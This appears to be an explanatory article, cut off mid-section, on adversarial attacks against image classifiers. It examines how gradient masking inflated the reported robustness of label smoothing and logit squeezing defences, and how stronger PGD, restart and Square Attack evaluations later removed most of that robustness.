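# Label smoothing and logit squeezing as defences against adversarial examples: the robustness claim and the evidence of gradient masking

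## How is robustness to adversarial examples measured, and how can the measurement mislead?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. A network that correctly labels a photograph as a horse may label an almost identical copy as a truck. Researchers have known of this effect in neural networks since 2013 and have proposed many defences. Two that need the least computation are label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly softened labels instead of all-or-nothing ones, and logit squeezing, which penalises the network for large output scores. In 2019 Shafahi, Ghiasi, Huang and Goldstein reported that these changes, combined with random noise on the training images, made classifiers about as robust as adversarial training,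 which takes much more computation. Stronger attacks on models trained by the same or similar recipes later removed most of that robustness. The way researchers measure robustness explains how a reported figure can be so far off.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier network outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and frogs, and a picture of a cat yields the logits 4, 2 and 0. A small change to the picture moves them to 2.5, 3 and 0.

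| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Original probabilities | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Logits after the change | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Probabilities after the change | 0.366 | 0.604 | 0.030 |

Training usually measures the network's error with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. In this example, the loss rises from 0.14 to 1.00. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The logit gap between cat and dog falls from 2.0 to −0.5, and the network's prediction changes from cat to dog when the gap passes zero. Some attacks therefore use the margin loss, the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, instead of the probabilities. These attacks often appear in tables as CW, after Carlini and Wagner,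 who proposed objectives of this kind.

### How an attack searches

A "slight" change to an image is usually defined by a bound, written ε, on how much any one pixel may change. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the bound is usually 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship, it is usually 8/255, or about 0.03. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack within the bound. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack.

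The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter. FGSM discards the sizes, keeps the signs, and moves every pixel by the full ε:

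x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where x is the image, y its true label and L the loss. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, no other change within the bound would raise it further, and the rise would equal ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so a great many tiny effects add up. Over a distance of ε, though, a network's loss is often anything but straight. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stressed that FGSM's purpose is speed and that nobody should expect it to find the closest adversarial example.

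Projected gradient descent (PGD) swaps the one long step for many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. It runs like this:

1. Shift every pixel by a random amount between −ε and +ε, to get a starting point inside the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
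3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the bound. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.
6. If time allows, restart from a different random point and keep the best result.

On the 0 to 255 scale, with ε at 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel whose original value is 100 might start at 105. Two upward steps would take it to 109, and the projection would then reduce it to 108.

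Adding steps and restarts to an attack takes only more computing time, and it can lower the measured robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 93.2% on an MNIST network with 40 steps and a single start, but 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

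All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and can use either a transfer attack or a query-based attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on another model and submits them to the target, because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a substitute model that needed only 800 queries to its target. Examples made this way fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and those hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. In a query-based attack, the attacker queries the target directly, without a substitute. SPSA, for instance, estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its value at pairs of randomly chosen nearby points.

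Anyone with white-box access can also run every black-box attack, so the best white-box attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as any black-box attack. Results for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fit this pattern. Its accuracy was 50.0% against seven-step PGD examples generated from the network itself, 64.2% against those from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% against those from a copy trained only on ordinary images.

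### Adversarial training and its price

The defence that Mądry and colleagues proposed is to train on the attack. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average of the *worst* loss within the bound small:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so training uses PGD to approximate it. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images and their correct labels. The attack has to start afresh for the next batch because the network has changed.

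Adversarial training is slow because each step of PGD takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much work as an ordinary parameter update. With a seven-step attack, each update therefore takes about eight times as much work as in ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) timed both on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, a separate paper from the one on label smoothing. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and the seven-step version took 5,418. For ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, they noted that earlier groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors. They listed label smoothing and logit squeezing among the alternatives developed to reduce this computation. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 architecture classified 95.2% of these images correctly after ordinary training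 and 87.3% after adversarial training.

Training on FGSM examples saves compute because each batch needs only one attack step. Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε the resulting networks had no robustness to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had already identified a reason in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). A network can do equally well on the training objective in two ways. Either no nearby image has a high loss, or such images exist but training has shaped the gradients so that a single step along them misses those images. A network of the second kind has no protection against an attack that searches better.

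Adversarial training with PGD has held up. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 by the lowest robust accuracy recorded for each. For most models, that is the accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but for a few, another attack has since produced a lower figure. As of April 2026, Mądry and colleagues' model was in 79th place with 44.04%, and an ordinarily trained network had 0.0%. The top model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it against ten-step PGD on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a different architecture,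 but the leaderboard does not list this result. Any 2019 claim to have matched adversarial training therefore refers to robust accuracy in the mid-forties.

Both of these newer recipes include label smoothing as a minor component. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, which used adversarial training in both cases, increasing label smoothing from 0 to 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 70.52% to 71.07%.

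A perfect score is probably unattainable. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 perturbed test images that had defeated their best model, and judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had blurred the object or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. They estimated human accuracy on the full attacked test set at about 90%, but this is a rough figure because the three people were part of the research team.

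### Why the figure is only an upper limit

True robustness is the share of images for which no change within the bound produces an error, but an attack measures only the share for which it failed to find such a change. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, whereas a failed one may have missed an adversarial example that exists. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower it. For the same reason, evaluators should pool their attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fail on 60% of images, but a different 60%, the pooled figure could be as low as 20%.

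For some models the limit is tight. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% with twenty-step PGD in 2017, and the leaderboard's figure is within two points of that despite years of improvement in attacks. For others the limit is loose even under AutoAttack. RobustBench lowered one model's robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20% after a transfer attack, and another's from 18.50% to 7.40% after an attack based partly on random search. A model that adds a filtering step to Bartoldson and colleagues' top-ranked model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack designed for the filter. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the higher figure as the best on CIFAR-10 in its survey of 98 robust models, which average 53.44%.

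The usual cause of a large gap is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist within the bound. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) used the term and showed that examples made on a substitute model could get past such defences. Suppose, for example, that an attack can change a single pixel by up to ε = 8. The loss falls gently as the pixel brightens from 100 to 103, then climbs steeply, and the label flips at 106. At 100 the gradient points towards darker values, so an attack that starts there moves down to 92 and finds nothing, even though 106 is within the bound. The same attack would have succeeded from a random start at 104.

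Gradients can also fail by vanishing. Multiplying the cat picture's original logits by ten, to 40, 20 and 0, doesn't change the network's answer, but it reduces the loss to about two billionths. A computer working with 32-bit numbers may round that to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

### The nine defences of 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences in papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows necessarily from the defence's design. Some of the seven put a non-differentiable operation in front of the network, so no correct gradient existed. Some added randomness, so each gradient was a noisy sample.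 Others ran the input through such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. When an operation was non-differentiable, they ran the network unchanged but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of that operation. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They counted six defences as completely broken, with accuracies between 0% and 9% under attack, and one as partly broken, at 55%. The two defences they did not break both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' model had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other had 15% at half the perturbation bound, close to the claimed figure.

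The paper also lists signs by which an evaluator can spot masked gradients, whether or not the designer intended them:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. FGSM should lose to PGD. If it wins, PGD's short steps have probably got stuck at a bump that one long step clears.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. With adversarial training added, it kept 80% accuracy against its authors' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues' own attack brought it down to 30%.
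- An unbounded attack fails on some images. With no limit on the change, every classifier's robust accuracy should be 0%. Mądry and colleagues observed that an ε above 0.5 already lets an attacker turn any image a uniform grey, and so doubted an earlier report of 70% accuracy at 0.7. The sign still turns up: in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one iterative attack at ε = 255/255 left a network with 16%.
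- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the bound.
- A larger bound does not bring the attack more successes.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs may not catch every case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a similar warning about its own checklist, which a worthless defence could satisfy in full. Masking can also occur in fully differentiable models, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents a severe case. Label smoothing and logit squeezing also leave the network differentiable and add no randomness at test time, so any gradient masking they cause must be learned in training.

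The same pattern appears in defences published since 2018. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network, and AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 61.8%. They then modified the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time. An attack designed for the defence reduced robust accuracy to about 11% on 100 test images. Their first attempt had underestimated robustness because a programming mistake, which the defence's author, Stanislav Fort, found, allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size.

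## What did Shafahi and colleagues claim, and how did they test it?

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, claimed that a classifier could become about as robust as an adversarially trained one without training on any adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 they reported slightly better results than adversarial training. They first examined what adversarial training changes inside a network, then looked for a way to produce the same changes with less computation.

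### A linear estimate of robustness

Their analysis rests on a formula for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. Take an image x with true class y and a rival class r, and write z_y and z_r for the two logits, so that the logit gap is z_y − z_r. Now add a perturbation δ to the image, and assume that near x the logits are straight-line functions of the pixels. The gap becomes

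(z_y − z_r) + δ · g, with g = ∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_r

Here g contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the gap grows as that value rises. As in FGSM, the most damaging change moves every value by the full ε, here against the sign of g. This lowers the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, a sum that Shafahi and colleagues call the gradient gap. The logit gap reaches zero at

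ε_L = logit gap / gradient gap = (z_y − z_r) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_r‖₁

With a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 100, for example, ε_L is 0.04, or about 10/255. An attack limited to 8/255 would lower the logit gap by about 3.1 and leave 0.9, so the network would still classify the image correctly. A gradient gap of 100 averages only 0.03 per value over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

To check the formula, Shafahi and colleagues compared the share of test images whose ε_L was above the perturbation bound with the network's accuracy under FGSM. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the formula predicted 54.97% accuracy and the measured accuracy was 56.22%. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, where the bound is almost ten times larger, the formula predicted 56.73% and the measured accuracy was 95.25%. They called this a good ballpark approximation, although the MNIST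 prediction was more than 38 percentage points too low. The formula also describes a one-step attack, so its agreement with FGSM on CIFAR-10 is little evidence about robustness to PGD.

### What adversarial training changes

According to the formula, a network can become more robust by widening the logit gap, by having smaller gradients, or by aligning the gradients of the true and rival logits, so that any change that lowers one logit also lowers the other. Shafahi and colleagues found that, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training narrows the logit gap but shrinks the gradient gap much more, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap rises. If the logit gap in the example fell from 4 to 1 while the gradient gap fell from 100 to 10, ε_L would rise from 0.04 to 0.1.

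They attributed the narrower logit gap to the training loss. A network under attack makes more mistakes, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so training makes the network less confident. The logits also shrank overall, more so when the training attack was stronger, but this didn't account for all of the narrowing.

Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the logit gap and the gradient gap were linked, so that training a model to have smaller logits might also shrink its gradients. They could have been wrong, because small logits could just as well be a side effect of robustness. Dividing every logit by ten also divides every gradient by ten and leaves ε_L unchanged, so the method could work only if the gradient gap fell by a larger factor than the logit gap.

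### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Label smoothing acts on the training labels. If y is the usual label, with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for each of the others, and N is the number of classes, the smoothed label is

y_smooth = y − α · (y − 1/N)

With ten classes and α = 0.2, the true class gets a label value of 0.82 and every other class gets 0.02. Shafahi and colleagues went as far as α = 0.95, which gives the true class 0.145 and every other class 0.095. Under ordinary labels the loss keeps falling as the logit gap grows, but under smoothed labels it is lowest when the gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two label values. That gap is about 3.7 at α = 0.2 and 0.42 at α = 0.95.

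Logit squeezing leaves the labels alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

minimise over θ the sum over batches of [ L(θ, X, Y) + β · ‖z(X)‖ ]

where X is a batch of images, Y its labels, and ‖z(X)‖ the square root of the sum of all the squared logits in the batch. For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 0, this norm is about 4.5. Subtracting 2 from each logit gives 2, 0 and −2, which lowers the norm to 2.8 without changing the probabilities. After that, the network can reduce the penalty only by drawing the logits together, which makes it less confident.

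The squeezing penalty came from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Their main method trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. As a control, they paired ordinary training images at random, most of them from different classes, and were surprised that this also raised measured robustness. They guessed that the pairing was making the logits smaller, so they penalised logit size directly. On MNIST, with random noise on the training images, the squeezed network scored 86.4% under a white-box PGD attack with 40 steps of 0.01 and a single restart, against 93.2% for adversarial training. They also tested label smoothing on ImageNet, where accuracy under white-box PGD was only 1.6%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that others might develop attacks against their defences.

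### The role of noise

Neither technique worked alone. On MNIST, every network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with smoothing or squeezing but without noise had 0.00% accuracy under 40-step white-box PGD. Adding Gaussian noise augmentation raised accuracy substantially. The table gives their MNIST results for label smoothing at α = 0.2 after 400,000 training iterations. The white-box attacks used the cross-entropy loss, and the transfer attack used examples from an ordinarily trained network.

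| Noise σ | White-box PGD | Transfer PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 29.33% |
| 0.1 | 15.59% | 63.73% |
| 0.2 | 55.50% | 76.46% |
| 0.3 | 70.97% | 85.38% |
| 0.5 | 76.81% | 89.50% |
| 0.7 | 66.34% | 88.60% |

Shafahi and colleagues argue that smoothing and squeezing shape the network's behaviour only at the training images, while an attack moves the image slightly away from anything the network has seen. Adding noise to the training images puts training points in that surrounding region. They found that smaller noise helped more against FGSM, while larger noise helped more against iterative attacks and attacks that use a random first step to "escape the flattened region". That wording raises a problem for the defence, because a flat region around each image with adversarial examples beyond it is a form of gradient masking.

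The paper's own measurements showed that the combinations also worked differently. Smoothing with noise made the gradients smaller and better aligned. Squeezing with noise also made them smaller but did not align them, and it widened the logit gap, which adversarial training narrows. As further evidence that the methods were alike, Shafahi and colleagues reported that on MNIST all three left roughly 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer inactive, but networks can have this in common without all being robust.

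### The reported results

Shafahi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common image-classification architecture, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at ε = 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD from a random start. They ran the attack once on the cross-entropy loss and once on the margin loss. In the table, σ is on the 0 to 255 scale, and every smoothing or squeezing model was trained for 160,000 iterations.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | FGSM, cross-entropy |
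|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% | 76.37% |
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% | 72.08% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 20 | 92.88% | 43.00% | 41.29% | 75.25% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% | 64.77% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% | 56.22% |

Accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, so the lower of the two PGD figures is the one to compare. On this measure, the squeezed model with σ = 20 led adversarial training by about three points, 48.78% to 45.84%, and it was more than five points better on clean images. The smoothing models had lower robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues calculated that the 80,000 iterations of seven-step adversarial training took as much computation as 640,000 ordinary ones, four times what the squeezed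 model needed. They also warned that training often failed at large values of β.

They also claimed an advantage under transfer attacks. Against seven-step PGD examples from the public model of Mądry and colleagues, the smoothing model with σ = 20 scored 72% to 73%, compared with 63% to 64% for adversarial training. The comparison isn't quite even, because the adversarially trained network faced examples from an independently trained copy of itself, whereas the smoothing model faced examples from a network trained differently. Transfer attacks tend to work best between similar models, which may explain part of the difference.

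On MNIST, the method was less robust than adversarial training. Its best network, which used label smoothing at α = 0.95 with σ = 0.3, scored 83.60% under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training. Training that network took two million iterations. With the same settings, accuracy was 74.02% after 400,000.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. A squeezed model scored 30.91% under 20-step PGD, compared with 17.08% for a model adversarially trained with only two steps of PGD. *Adversarial Training for Free!*, also by Shafahi and colleagues, lists the same two-step model beside one trained with seven steps, which scored 22.76%. Under 100-step PGD, the squeezed model fell to 26.47%, while the seven-step model scored 22.52%. The squeezed model's lead over the seven-step model therefore shrank from about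 eight points to about four as the attack got longer. They reported CIFAR-100 figures only for attacks on the cross-entropy loss.

### The authors' checks for gradient masking

Shafahi and colleagues knew that a defence could score well because PGD failed to find adversarial examples that existed, and they tested for this on the CIFAR-10 model trained with logit squeezing (β = 10, σ = 30).

Repeating the 20-step attack on the cross-entropy loss from random starting points reduced accuracy from 52.3% with one start to 49.86% with nine, by which point accuracy had levelled off.

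**More steps.** Here they attacked the margin loss. The figures for adversarial training at 20 and 100 steps, the latter from *Adversarial Training for Free!*, allow a comparison:

| PGD steps, margin loss | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 49.73% | 45.33% | 42.36% | 41.58% | 40.94% |
| Adversarial training | 46.90% | – | 46.52% | – | – |

The squeezed model's accuracy under attack fell by over seven points between 20 and 100 steps, while the adversarially trained model's fell by less than half a point. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that extra steps did not greatly affect robustness, but conceded that their model was less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks. The paper's most striking result, the CIFAR-10 lead in white-box robustness, therefore depended on stopping the attack at around 20 steps. They pointed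 to the model's remaining advantages, among them its accuracy under one-step attacks, but this accuracy is irrelevant to the worst case because an attacker with white-box access can run PGD instead.

In an effectively unbounded attack, with ε at 255 and 200 steps, accuracy fell to 0.00%. This shows little more than that the gradients did not fail completely, because at half that bound an attacker can already turn any image a uniform grey. At ε = 50, six times the usual bound, the model still classified 14.48% of images correctly after a 30-step attack.

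Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around each of eight test images along two random directions and saw a smooth surface. In other plots, which used one random direction and the sign of the gradient, the loss changed mostly along the gradient direction. They took this as evidence against gradient masking. But following the gradient can increase the loss and still lead away from much higher loss elsewhere within the perturbation bound, and they plotted only eight of the 10,000 test images.

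The most obvious omission is an attack with both many restarts and many steps. Shafahi and colleagues varied these one at a time, and on different losses. They also reported no search over the step size and no gradient-free attack, such as SPSA. *Adversarial Training for Free!*, which has three of the same authors, describes gradient-free attacks as superior where a defence masks its gradients. The February 2019 checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes the step-size search and gradient-free attacks, but not the combined attack. It also recommends transfer attacks from a model as similar as possible to the target, which here would have meant a second squeezed network. The checklist treats an attack as long enough if doubling the number of steps gains nothing, but going from 20 to 40 steps lowered the squeezed model's accuracy by 4.4 points.

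### Warning signs in the tables

Some of the paper's other figures also suggest gradient masking, although each has a more innocent reading.

The smoothing model with α = 0.95 and σ = 30 had 53.93% accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy loss and 40.68% on the margin loss. Both attacks search for misclassified images within the same bound, so the cross-entropy attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test images. With σ = 40 and 320,000 iterations, the accuracies were 46.82% and 19.27%. For the adversarially trained network, they differed by one percentage point. No single loss works best on every model, and Shafahi and colleagues reported both results. But if changing the loss can reveal that many more failures, changing the attack further might reveal others.

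It is probably best to ignore one entry that looks like a textbook case of gradient masking. A label smoothing model with α = 0.9, σ = 30 and 80,000 iterations had 2.04% accuracy under FGSM but 33.89% under 20-step PGD, and Athalye and colleagues list one-step attacks that beat iterative ones as a sign of masking. But the same model scored about 10% on every transfer attack, no better than guessing among ten classes, while models with nearly the same settings scored about 68%. A mistake in the evaluation, such as loading the wrong copy of the network, would explain these numbers at least as well as masking would.

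The MNIST results are harder to explain away. The adversarially trained network is the one from Mądry and colleagues, and all the others had 400,000 iterations and noise of σ = 0.5:

| MNIST training | White-box PGD | Transfer PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 11.24% | 89.44% |
| Noise and squeezing, β = 0.5 | 72.44% | 89.48% |
| Noise and squeezing, β = 2 | 79.13% | 89.47% |
| Noise and smoothing, α = 0.2 | 76.81% | 89.50% |
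| Adversarial training | 93.20% | 96.81% |

Adding squeezing or smoothing raised accuracy under white-box attack by more than 60 points but did not change accuracy under transfer attack. If the added term had removed adversarial examples, it should also have stopped at least some of the transferred ones. A term that only made the network's own gradients less useful to an attacker would produce this pattern, because a transfer attack never uses those gradients.

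These results may also have an explanation other than gradient masking. The transferred examples came from an ordinarily trained network, which is a weak source, and noise alone already stopped most of them. White-box attacks also did more damage than transfer attacks on every network in the table, so the usual sign of masking, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, is absent. But transfer accuracy could have been higher, since adversarial training reached 96.81% on the same test. Evidence from retrained networks favours masking. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own MNIST network with a squeezing weight of 0.5 and noise of 0.5. They measured 70.6% accuracy under standard PGD, then reduced it to 5.0% with larger steps and many restarts.

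## What happened when these defences were attacked harder?

In October 2018, a year before the 2019 paper by Shafahi and colleagues, Mosbach and colleagues used a strong attack to test logit squeezing and the other defences that Kannan and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. Kannan and colleagues had not released their networks trained with logit squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, adding Gaussian noise to the images as Kannan and colleagues had done. Shafahi and colleagues do not cite this work, although it bears directly on their method.

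### Larger steps and many restarts

Mosbach and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a squeezing weight of 0.5 and noise of 0.5, the same values Shafahi and colleagues used for one of the networks in their 2019 paper. It scored 70.6% under PGD with the usual settings (40 steps of 0.01, one start, a bound of 0.3). The matching network scored 72.44% under a 40-step attack at the same bound. The retrained network is therefore a fair substitute for the original, although the two scores are this close partly by luck. Shafahi and colleagues got only 57.57% from the same values with a quarter as many training iterations.

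The usual attack settings, 40 steps of 0.01, favour the defence. They can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the permitted range, from 0.3 below the original value to 0.3 above it, is 0.6 wide, so an attack that starts near one end can't reach the other. Mosbach and colleagues tried different step sizes and numbers of steps and chose 200 steps of about 0.2, which cut the squeezed network's accuracy to 39.0%. When they ran that attack from 10,000 random starting points per image, accuracy fell to 5.0%. The table also gives their results on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where they used a bound of 16/255 and 100 restarts.

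| Network | Usual PGD settings | More and larger steps | The same with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing and noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing and noise | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, squeezing and noise | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

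Ten thousand restarts of 200 steps come to two million gradient steps for an image on which every restart fails, 50,000 times the usual number. Even if no real attacker would do that much work, the effort needed to find an adversarial example doesn't change whether one exists. The same attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about seven points. Nearly half of the squeezed network's drop in accuracy came from changing the step settings alone, which takes five times the usual work.

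The MNIST result also shows that a few restarts prove little. Shafahi and colleagues stopped at nine because accuracy had levelled off. Suppose that, for some image, one random start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example. Nine starts would find it less than 1% of the time, so accuracy would seem to have levelled off even though ten thousand starts would almost certainly find it.

On CIFAR-10, the squeezed network beat adversarial training by 11 points under the usual attack settings, much as in the 2019 paper, but trailed it by five points under the strongest attack. This test separates the two methods poorly because its bound of 16/255 is twice the usual one, and adversarial training also kept only 6.7% accuracy. The test also used a small 20-layer network with a squeezing weight of 0.25, whereas Shafahi and colleagues used a Wide ResNet with a weight of 10. The result is therefore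 weak evidence of how much robustness a heavily squeezed network might keep at 8/255.

The contrast is clearer on Tiny ImageNet at the same bound. The attack there had to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing just any mistake. Even so, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 0.8%, barely above the 0.4% of an ordinarily trained network, while an adversarially trained network kept 16.3%.

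### An attack without gradients

A restarted PGD attack still follows gradients, so its success shows that adversarial examples exist but only hints at why they were hard to find. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, went at the same squeezed networks, which Mosbach and colleagues had made public, with a method that uses no gradients at all. It needs only the scores that the network returns for each class:

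1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and move each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set all the pixels in it to +ε or −ε from their original values, with one random sign for each colour channel.
3. Submit the new image and compare the true class's score with the highest wrong one.
4. Keep the change if the gap has narrowed, and otherwise undo it.
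5. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out.

For the squeezed networks, the first squares covered 30% of the image, about 15 by 15 pixels on a 28-by-28 MNIST digit. Misleading gradients don't affect this kind of search. In the earlier example of a pixel at 100, where the label flips at 106 but the gradient points the other way, Square Attack would change the pixel to 92 or 108 and check the score, so it could find the mistake without using the gradient.

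With one run of at most 20,000 queries per image, it left the MNIST network with 2.6%:

| Attack on the squeezed networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, usual settings, one start | 70.6% | 27.0% |
| PGD, best settings, many restarts | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| SPSA | 54.1% | 13.6% |
| Bandits | 37.3% | 27.7% |
| SignHunter | 65.7% | 13.2% |
| Square Attack, one run | 2.6% | 7.2% |

This is direct evidence of gradient masking. Square Attack uses less information than PGD but beat PGD with the usual settings by 68 points, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. It also matched PGD with 10,000 restarts while using about a hundredth as many passes through the network. The same paper shows that Square Attack is not simply stronger on everything. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where the defence is real, 50 runs of Square Attack left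 accuracy at 88.25%, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack on record at the time.

The evidence of gradient masking is weaker on CIFAR-10. Square Attack beat a single run of PGD by about 20 points, but PGD with 100 restarts did better than either, so the network's gradients were unreliable but still useful for attacking it.

The other three attacks in the table are also black-box methods, but none was nearly as effective on MNIST. SPSA and Bandits estimate the slope of the loss, and SignHunter estimates only the slope's signs, so a misleading slope misleads all three even when their estimates are accurate. Mosbach and colleagues gave SPSA 8,192 sampled points at each of 200 steps, about 1.6 million evaluations per image, yet the MNIST network kept more than half of its accuracy. An evaluator who checked for masking with SPSA alone would have lowered the reported figure by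 16 points and probably still believed the defence worked.

### Label smoothing without noise

All of these results concern logit squeezing. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested label smoothing without the noise. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at a range of smoothing levels α and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Accuracy under attack became substantial once α exceeded 0.3 and was highest at α = 0.9, where the network scored 74.83% under attack and 94.74% on clean images. Taken at face value, that is better than the 73.71% of the model at the top of RobustBench in April 2026, and it took no more compute than ordinary training.

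This result also contrasts with the MNIST results of Shafahi and colleagues, where label smoothing without noise gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD. The two results don't contradict each other, because the data, the bound and the networks all differed, but they show how much the apparent effect of smoothing depends on the set-up.

Fu and colleagues then tried a wider set of attacks on this network and on an adversarially trained one:

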